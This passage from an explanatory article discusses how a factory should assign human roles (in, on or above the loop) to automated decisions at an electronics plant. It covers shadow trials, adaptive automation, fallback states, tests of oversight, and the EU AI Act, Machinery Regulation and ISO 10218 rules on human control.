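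Participation is harder when the new system threatens the participants' jobs. A technician who explains how she recognises a failing fan may be helping to develop the software that replaces her. The European Commission lists a lack of trust between employers and employees as an obstacle to organisational learning, because people share knowledge less readily when trust is missing. The company could agree in advance to retrain the people affected or to reduce posts only as people leave. Without such a commitment, consultation may still improve a screen layout, but workers have good reason to withhold their most valuable knowledge.

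## Which role should a person have in each factory decision?

A company that wants technicians to help design their own work has to ask them about specific decisions. "Should we automate inspection?" is too broad a question. At the electronics plant, inspection includes passing a clearly good board, judging a doubtful one, stopping a line that makes too many bad ones, and deciding what counts as bad. Each of these may need a different role, so it makes little sense to call a whole factory "human in the loop" or "human on the loop".

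Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model*, an article based on interviews with software executives, argues that "human in the loop" doesn't specify which decisions need approval, how quickly someone must respond or who remains accountable. It proposes sorting decisions by consequence, reversibility and uncertainty. These criteria are a sensible start, but the right role also depends on whether the person has the time to act and the information to judge.

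### Five questions

Before choosing a role, the plant should write each decision as an action, such as "scrap this board", and note what happens if nobody does anything. It can then ask five questions:

1. How fast does harm follow? Compare the time to harm with the time a person needs to notice, diagnose and act, including on a busy day. If the person is too slow, the response has to be automatic.
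2. How many decisions arise? Multiply the number per hour by the minutes each one takes. As the total approaches a full hour, a queue builds up, and the person can't be in the loop for all of them.
3. Can the action be undone? If not, someone should approve it beforehand, as long as there is time. If it can, correcting it afterwards may be cheaper.
4. Can a person see what is needed to judge it? Someone who sees only a defect score adds delay and little else. The plant should give her better information or drop the approval.
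5. Can the goal be stated fully? If a rule covers nearly every case, someone can set it from above the loop. If people can recognise a good decision but can't define one, they have to stay closer to the individual cases.

The answers about time and numbers come first because they rule roles out, while the other three help to choose among the roles that are left. If harm comes too fast for a person to respond and engineers can't build a reliable automatic response, no role is left and the plant has to change the process, for example by slowing it down or adding a buffer. In the worst cases, Bainbridge advised against building the process at all.

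### Four decisions at the electronics plant

| | Stop a placement machine when someone opens its cover | Judge a board that the camera model is unsure of | Keep eight lines running | Rank products when capacity is short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | Under a second | None while the board is held | Minutes | Days |
| Number of decisions | A few a day | 30 an hour per line | About 7 calls an hour | One ranking a month, which the scheduler applies about ten times a day |
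| Can it be undone? | The stop can, an injury can't | No, once the board is scrapped or shipped | Mostly | Yes, until a changeover begins |
| Can a person see enough? | Yes, but not in time | Yes, with the board in her hand | Yes, on the screen and at the machine | She can see the orders, but not whether a better plan exists |
| Can the goal be stated? | Yes: nothing moves while the cover is open | No, because some defects are new | Partly, because faults vary | Mostly, as weights and limits |
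| Role | None at the moment of stopping; people above the loop answer for the design | In the loop | On the loop | Above the loop |

If the head of the placement machine moves at one metre a second and a worker's hand is 30 centimetres away, the head reaches it in 0.3 seconds. A technician on the loop couldn't press a button in time, even if she were already watching the right one of the plant's 24 placement machines. Engineers therefore use a safety-rated circuit, which they design to stop the machine even if part of the circuit fails. They are responsible for choosing the switch, calculating the stopping distance and scheduling tests. A person should be in the loop for restarting the machine, because that decision can wait while she checks whether anyone's hand is inside.

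The doubtful board can also wait for the inspector. If she were on the loop instead, boards that the model can't judge would be scrapped or released by default unless she intervened. Suppose half of the 30 boards an hour that the model refers from one line are good. Scrapping them all would waste 15 good boards an hour, while releasing them all would ship 15 bad ones. Holding them for her delays each board by an average of two minutes, according to the earlier queue calculation.

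The technician supervising eight lines could not keep up if she were in the loop. If each line makes one small correction a minute to its printing or placement, she would have to approve 480 an hour, or one every 7.5 seconds. Being above the loop would not work either, because somebody has to clear a jammed feeder by hand, and the line would stand idle for days if that were left to a weekly review.

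The choice is closer for product priorities. A planner could easily approve ten schedule changes a day, so workload doesn't rule out a role in the loop. But she can't tell whether a better schedule existed, and a planner on the next shift might favour different customers. A ranking set in advance applies equally to both shifts, and other people can read it and argue about it. The planner should still approve the few decisions that the plant can't reverse, such as telling a customer that an order will be late.

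Because the method assigns one decision at a time, somebody also has to add up each person's assignments. The technician already spends 58 percent of her time on eight lines, and judging the doubtful boards from just one line would take another 50 percent. Each assignment looks reasonable on its own, but together they would take 108 percent of her day. The combined tasks can also make a bad job, which nobody would discover by answering the five questions.

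### Shadow operation

The right role for a person in a decision changes as software improves and staff learn, so a plant needs a way to move decisions from one role to another. The safest first step is shadow operation, in which people decide as before and the new software's decisions are recorded but not carried out. The plant then compares the software's decisions with those people made.

Suppose new scheduling software shadows a planner for 30 days, and they agree on 270 of 300 decisions. A second planner, who doesn't know which answer came from whom, prefers the software's answer in 18 of the other 30 cases and the first planner's in 12. Those 12 cases matter most, because they may have something in common, such as orders from one awkward customer. The 270 agreements don't prove that the software was right, since it and the planner could be making the same mistake.

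Shadow operation also can't show what would happen if the scheduler's decisions were carried out. If the scheduler always put off cleaning the stencils, the trial wouldn't show any clogging, because the line would still follow the planner's schedule, which keeps them clean. The trial is also likely to miss rare events. A fault that occurs once in five years has less than a 2 percent chance of turning up in 30 days. Simulation or a trial on one line can fill some of these gaps.

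In the usual next step, the software recommends actions and a person approves them. An executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks told Manufacturing Today that most of its customers start this way, with agents that propose network rules but can't apply them. This arrangement is a weaker test than shadow operation because the reviewer has seen the recommendation and may lean towards it. The article argues for widening authority one class of decision at a time, since ranking alerts well isn't evidence that an agent can safely cut off part of a factory's network.

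In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) propose a shared software service that handles every agent's requests for approval, which makes it easier to apply one policy across many agents. They would use reviewers' past decisions to decide when to give an agent more authority. Repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that the agent can safely take them alone, while frequent overrides may call for tighter limits. But approval rates don't show whether reviewers were really checking, so the plant needs separate evidence of that.

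A factory should reduce a model's authority as readily as it increases it. Manufacturing Today recommends an automatic reduction when data, production conditions or the model's behaviour change. The electronics plant could base such a rule on its random checks of boards that the cameras passed. Checking one board in 100 from all eight lines gives a sample of about 380 per eight-hour shift, and the rule could withdraw the cameras' authority when a sample contains four or more defective boards. If 0.2 percent of passed boards are normally defective, a sample contains fewer than one on average and would reach four by chance in less than one shift in 100. If the rate rises to 1 percent, the sample would reach four in slightly over half of shifts, so the rule would usually act within two shifts.

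### Adaptive automation

Shadow trials change roles over weeks, while adaptive automation moves tasks between the person and the machine during the work, based on the person's workload, performance or time since last doing the task. The system makes these switches, whereas the person chooses them in the "adaptable" arrangement that Le Blanc and colleagues tested.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a version of this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). Participants did a flight task like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment, with automation watching the engines, over three 30-minute sessions. At first, all the groups detected few of the automation's failures. Halfway through the second session, one group took over the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only the members who had been monitoring badly took over. Once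 the automation was back on, both groups caught significantly more failures than people who had never taken over. The ten-minute takeover resembles the spell of hands-on control that Bainbridge had recommended. It would fill about 2 percent of an eight-hour shift, so a factory could copy the idea using little of its workers' time.

Another experiment is closer to the technician's job. In *Adaptive automation for human supervision of multiple uninhabited vehicles* (2009), Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser had people supervise several simulated air and ground vehicles at once. Some had no help, some always had software that recognised targets, and some got that software only when they began to miss changes on the display. Both kinds of help were better than none, but help given only when needed improved change detection and reduced workload more than permanent help did.

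Automated help seems to work better when it starts as the operator becomes overloaded. Glenn Wilson and Russell (2007), in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, used physiological signals to detect overload. Operators performed better with help at those moments than at random times, and better still when the researchers set the trigger for each operator individually. *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) is less encouraging. Automation took over a simulated control task for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time. Longer periods of automation freed attention for a second, monitoring task, but performance and situation awareness on the main task depended mostly on how much the automation did,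 not on how long it ran.

All four were simulations, and none involved a production line. A factory would also need to choose its triggers carefully. Suppose the plant let the camera model decide more cases by itself whenever the inspector had more than ten boards waiting. Her queue grows fastest when a printer goes out of alignment, so the plant would remove the human check during a fault, when the model's confidence is lowest. Slowing the line or calling a second inspector would relieve her and keep the check in place. Help should also start and stop at different queue lengths. If it begins at ten boards and ends at four, the arrangement won't flip back and forth with each board. A light at the inspection station should show which arrangement is in force.

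### Fallback and handover

When the software can't continue and nobody is ready to take over, the process needs a safe state, a condition it can stay in without causing harm until someone acts. For the reflow oven, that means heaters off and no boards inside. For the scheduler, it could be the last plan a person approved, which the lines can follow for the rest of the shift.

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if a signal confirming the connection doesn't arrive within a set time. The plant could apply the same principle to any request to a person. If the technician doesn't answer within ten minutes, the software goes to the safe state instead of carrying out its proposal. By the earlier calculation, she would miss about 8 percent of ten-minute windows because of line repairs alone.

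In a handover, the person also needs enough information to begin. Cheng and Cheng would have an agent send the current state of the task, the proposed action, its confidence and the limits that apply. A technician also needs to know what the software has already tried and how long she has. She can start from "Line 6 runs out of capacitors in 20 minutes; no stock on lines 1 to 5; reel on order, due in 3 hours", but not from "Scheduling exception on line 6". Cheng and Cheng's service also finds the right person for each decision and a suitable way to reach them, since a message that needs an answer in ten minutes shouldn't go by email. The software should hold the process steady or in its safe state until she confirms that she has taken over. Otherwise it may give up control while she thinks it is still running the process.

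A fallback to people works only if enough of them are available. If the plant withdraws the cameras' authority, inspectors have to check every board again. At five seconds a board, each inspector can check 720 an hour. With the five inspectors left after automation, the plant can check 3,600 of its 4,800 boards an hour and has to slow its lines by a quarter. A plant that has kept only two inspectors has in effect lost this fallback, even if its procedures still include it.

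### Testing whether oversight works

The simplest test is to plant faults, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, for example by sending the inspector ten defective boards a week marked "pass". The plant has to list their serial numbers so that none of these boards reaches a customer. If the inspector catches eight out of ten, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 44 to 97 percent. Catching 40 out of 50 narrows the range to between 66 and 90 percent, so the plant should combine several weeks of results before drawing conclusions about anyone.

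For rare faults, a drill can measure the whole response. A supervisor might simulate an oven jam without warning and time how long the technician takes to notice it, find the cause and act. The plant should then compare the technician's slowest times, not the average, with the time the fault takes to cause harm. Twenty successful drills in a row show only that the failure rate is probably below 15 percent, by the rule of thumb given earlier (3 ÷ 20). A 15 percent failure rate would be far too high for a hand inside a placement machine, which is another reason to make that stop automatic.

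Time to detect is easy to measure in a misleading way. Suppose a plant deliberately introduces ten slow drifts in printer alignment. The technician finds seven, after four minutes on average, and has still not noticed the other three by the end of the shift. The four-minute average leaves out these worst cases, so the plant should also report the share of faults missed. It also has to measure from when each fault begins, because measuring from the alarm would hide any delay in the alarm.

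Plants should also check how many overrides were right. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 40 of them wrong, and an inspector overrules 50. If 30 of her overrides are right and 20 wrong, errors fall from 40 to 30. If only 20 are right, errors rise to 50. If overruling a correct recommendation is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, more than half of her overrides must be right for her to help.

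The two kinds of mistake often have unequal costs, though. If shipping a bad board costs ten times as much as scrapping a good one, overruling a "pass" is worthwhile whenever the inspector is right more than one time in 11. A manager who saw that most of the inspector's overrides were wrong might tell her to trust the model more, and so lose money.

People above the loop need testing too. Someone could put a wrong oven setting, with its likely effects, into a practice copy of the weekly figures and see whether the production manager notices. Each time the manager misses a real wrong setting in a weekly review, the damage continues for another week, which came to 2,016 boards on one line in the earlier example.

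### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The supplier can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the company that uses it, and the measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting.

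The article doesn't prescribe one of the roles. It requires two people to confirm a result for only one use, remote biometric identification, and allows exceptions even there. The right to reverse an output suits someone in the loop, and a stop button suits someone on it. A manager who only reads weekly reports would probably not be enough alone, because the article refers to oversight during use and intervening in operation. It doesn't set the number of cases per person, the detection time, or the minimum share of faults caught. The supplier and the factory have to choose those figures, and the tests above are one way to justify them.

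As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet apply to anyone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from most of the rules until its design changes significantly.

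### When does AI in machinery count as high-risk?

AI in a machine is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the machine itself, and the law requires an outside body to assess it. The Omnibus narrowed the first condition. A component now counts as a safety component only if its purpose is to prevent harm to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for performance, convenience, automation or quality control doesn't count if no safety aspect is involved.

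The second condition depends on the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of equipment that need outside assessment. Two concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", either as separate components or built into a machine.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is therefore crucial, and open to dispute. It might cover only software that keeps learning after installation. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* reads it more broadly, to include some models whose parameters no longer change but which were trained to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek, a certification company, stands to gain work from a broad reading, but a manufacturer that relies on the narrow one risks being wrong.

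| System at the electronics plant | High-risk? | Main rule on the human role |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras that check solder joints | Normally not, as quality control | The company must support its staff's AI literacy |
| Learned vision software that stops a machine when it sees a hand | Yes, if it counts as self-evolving | Machinery Regulation, with further AI rules due by August 2028 |
| Scheduler that gives overtime to whoever works fastest | Probably, because it allocates work by individual behaviour | Article 14, from 2 December 2027 |
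| Scheduler that only moves orders between lines | Normally not | None specific to oversight |

The law thus regulates the automatic stop most closely. The plant can largely decide who judges doubtful boards, who supervises the lines and who ranks the products, unless one of those decisions affects safety or treats workers according to how they behave.

### What the Omnibus changed for machinery

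Article 14 will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, even when that AI is high-risk, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where few of the Act's own rules apply. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer should then need one assessment for the machine and its AI instead of two, and that how much protection remains will depend on what the Commission writes.

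The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, and until then the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force. For about a year and a half after that, manufacturers may have to work from the Regulation's existing text without the added AI requirements. Several parts of that text, as EUR-Lex gives it, already concern the human role:

- Emergency stop devices must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". A manufacturer can't rely on somebody pressing a red button where a guard or an automatic stop should do the job.
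- Designers must reduce fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking into account principles such as avoiding a work rate set by the machine and avoiding monitoring that needs lengthy concentration.
- Self-evolving control systems must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Machines designed to operate with varying autonomy should, where relevant, communicate to operators what they are going to do and why.
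- Users must, where applicable, be able to test the safety functions.

The most specific rule covers driverless vehicles. If the plant used one to carry reels of components, it would, where relevant, need a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely, stop or start the vehicle, or move it to a safe position. The vehicle must not operate while this function is off, so the law requires someone to be able to supervise on the loop. The law can't ensure that this person is paying attention, so the vehicle's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives it an order.

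The manufacturer still has to carry out the risk assessment and decide which of these requirements apply. The Regulation gives no figure for "lengthy" concentration, so a designer has to find one elsewhere, for example in vigilance research such as Mackworth's. The Regulation also covers the machine but not the staffing, so a factory could later assign sixteen lines to a technician whose screen was designed for monitoring four.

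### ISO 10218:2025 for industrial robots

Robot makers get more detail from ISO 10218, an international safety standard revised in 2025. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that the first part is for robot manufacturers and the second is for integrators, the companies that install robots in a working cell. This split reflects how robots reach a factory. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine because its dangers also depend on the tool it holds, the parts it handles and the people nearby.

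The new edition states more explicitly what the robot must do without relying on a person. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 version of the first part required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 version requires more than 20. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists other changes, including rules on operating modes, cybersecurity and robots intended to work alongside people.

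Operating modes determine the person's role most directly. Under a rule that goes back to earlier editions, when a technician programs a robot from inside its cell, the robot can move no faster than 250 millimetres a second, and she must hold a switch in its middle position. The robot stops if she lets go or clenches her hand in alarm, so she is in the loop for every movement. Once she leaves the cell and selects automatic mode, guards and sensors protect people, and she is at most on the loop.

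The standard is voluntary, but following it can help a manufacturer show that a robot meets the law. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, reports that the EU listed both parts on 7 September 2026 as harmonised standards under the old Machinery Directive. That directive ends on 20 January 2027, so manufacturers should check whether the listing also counts under the new Regulation. The integrator still has to assess the risks of each cell and choose its safeguards. The standard is about injuries, so a robot can comply with it and still place the wrong components on circuit boards.
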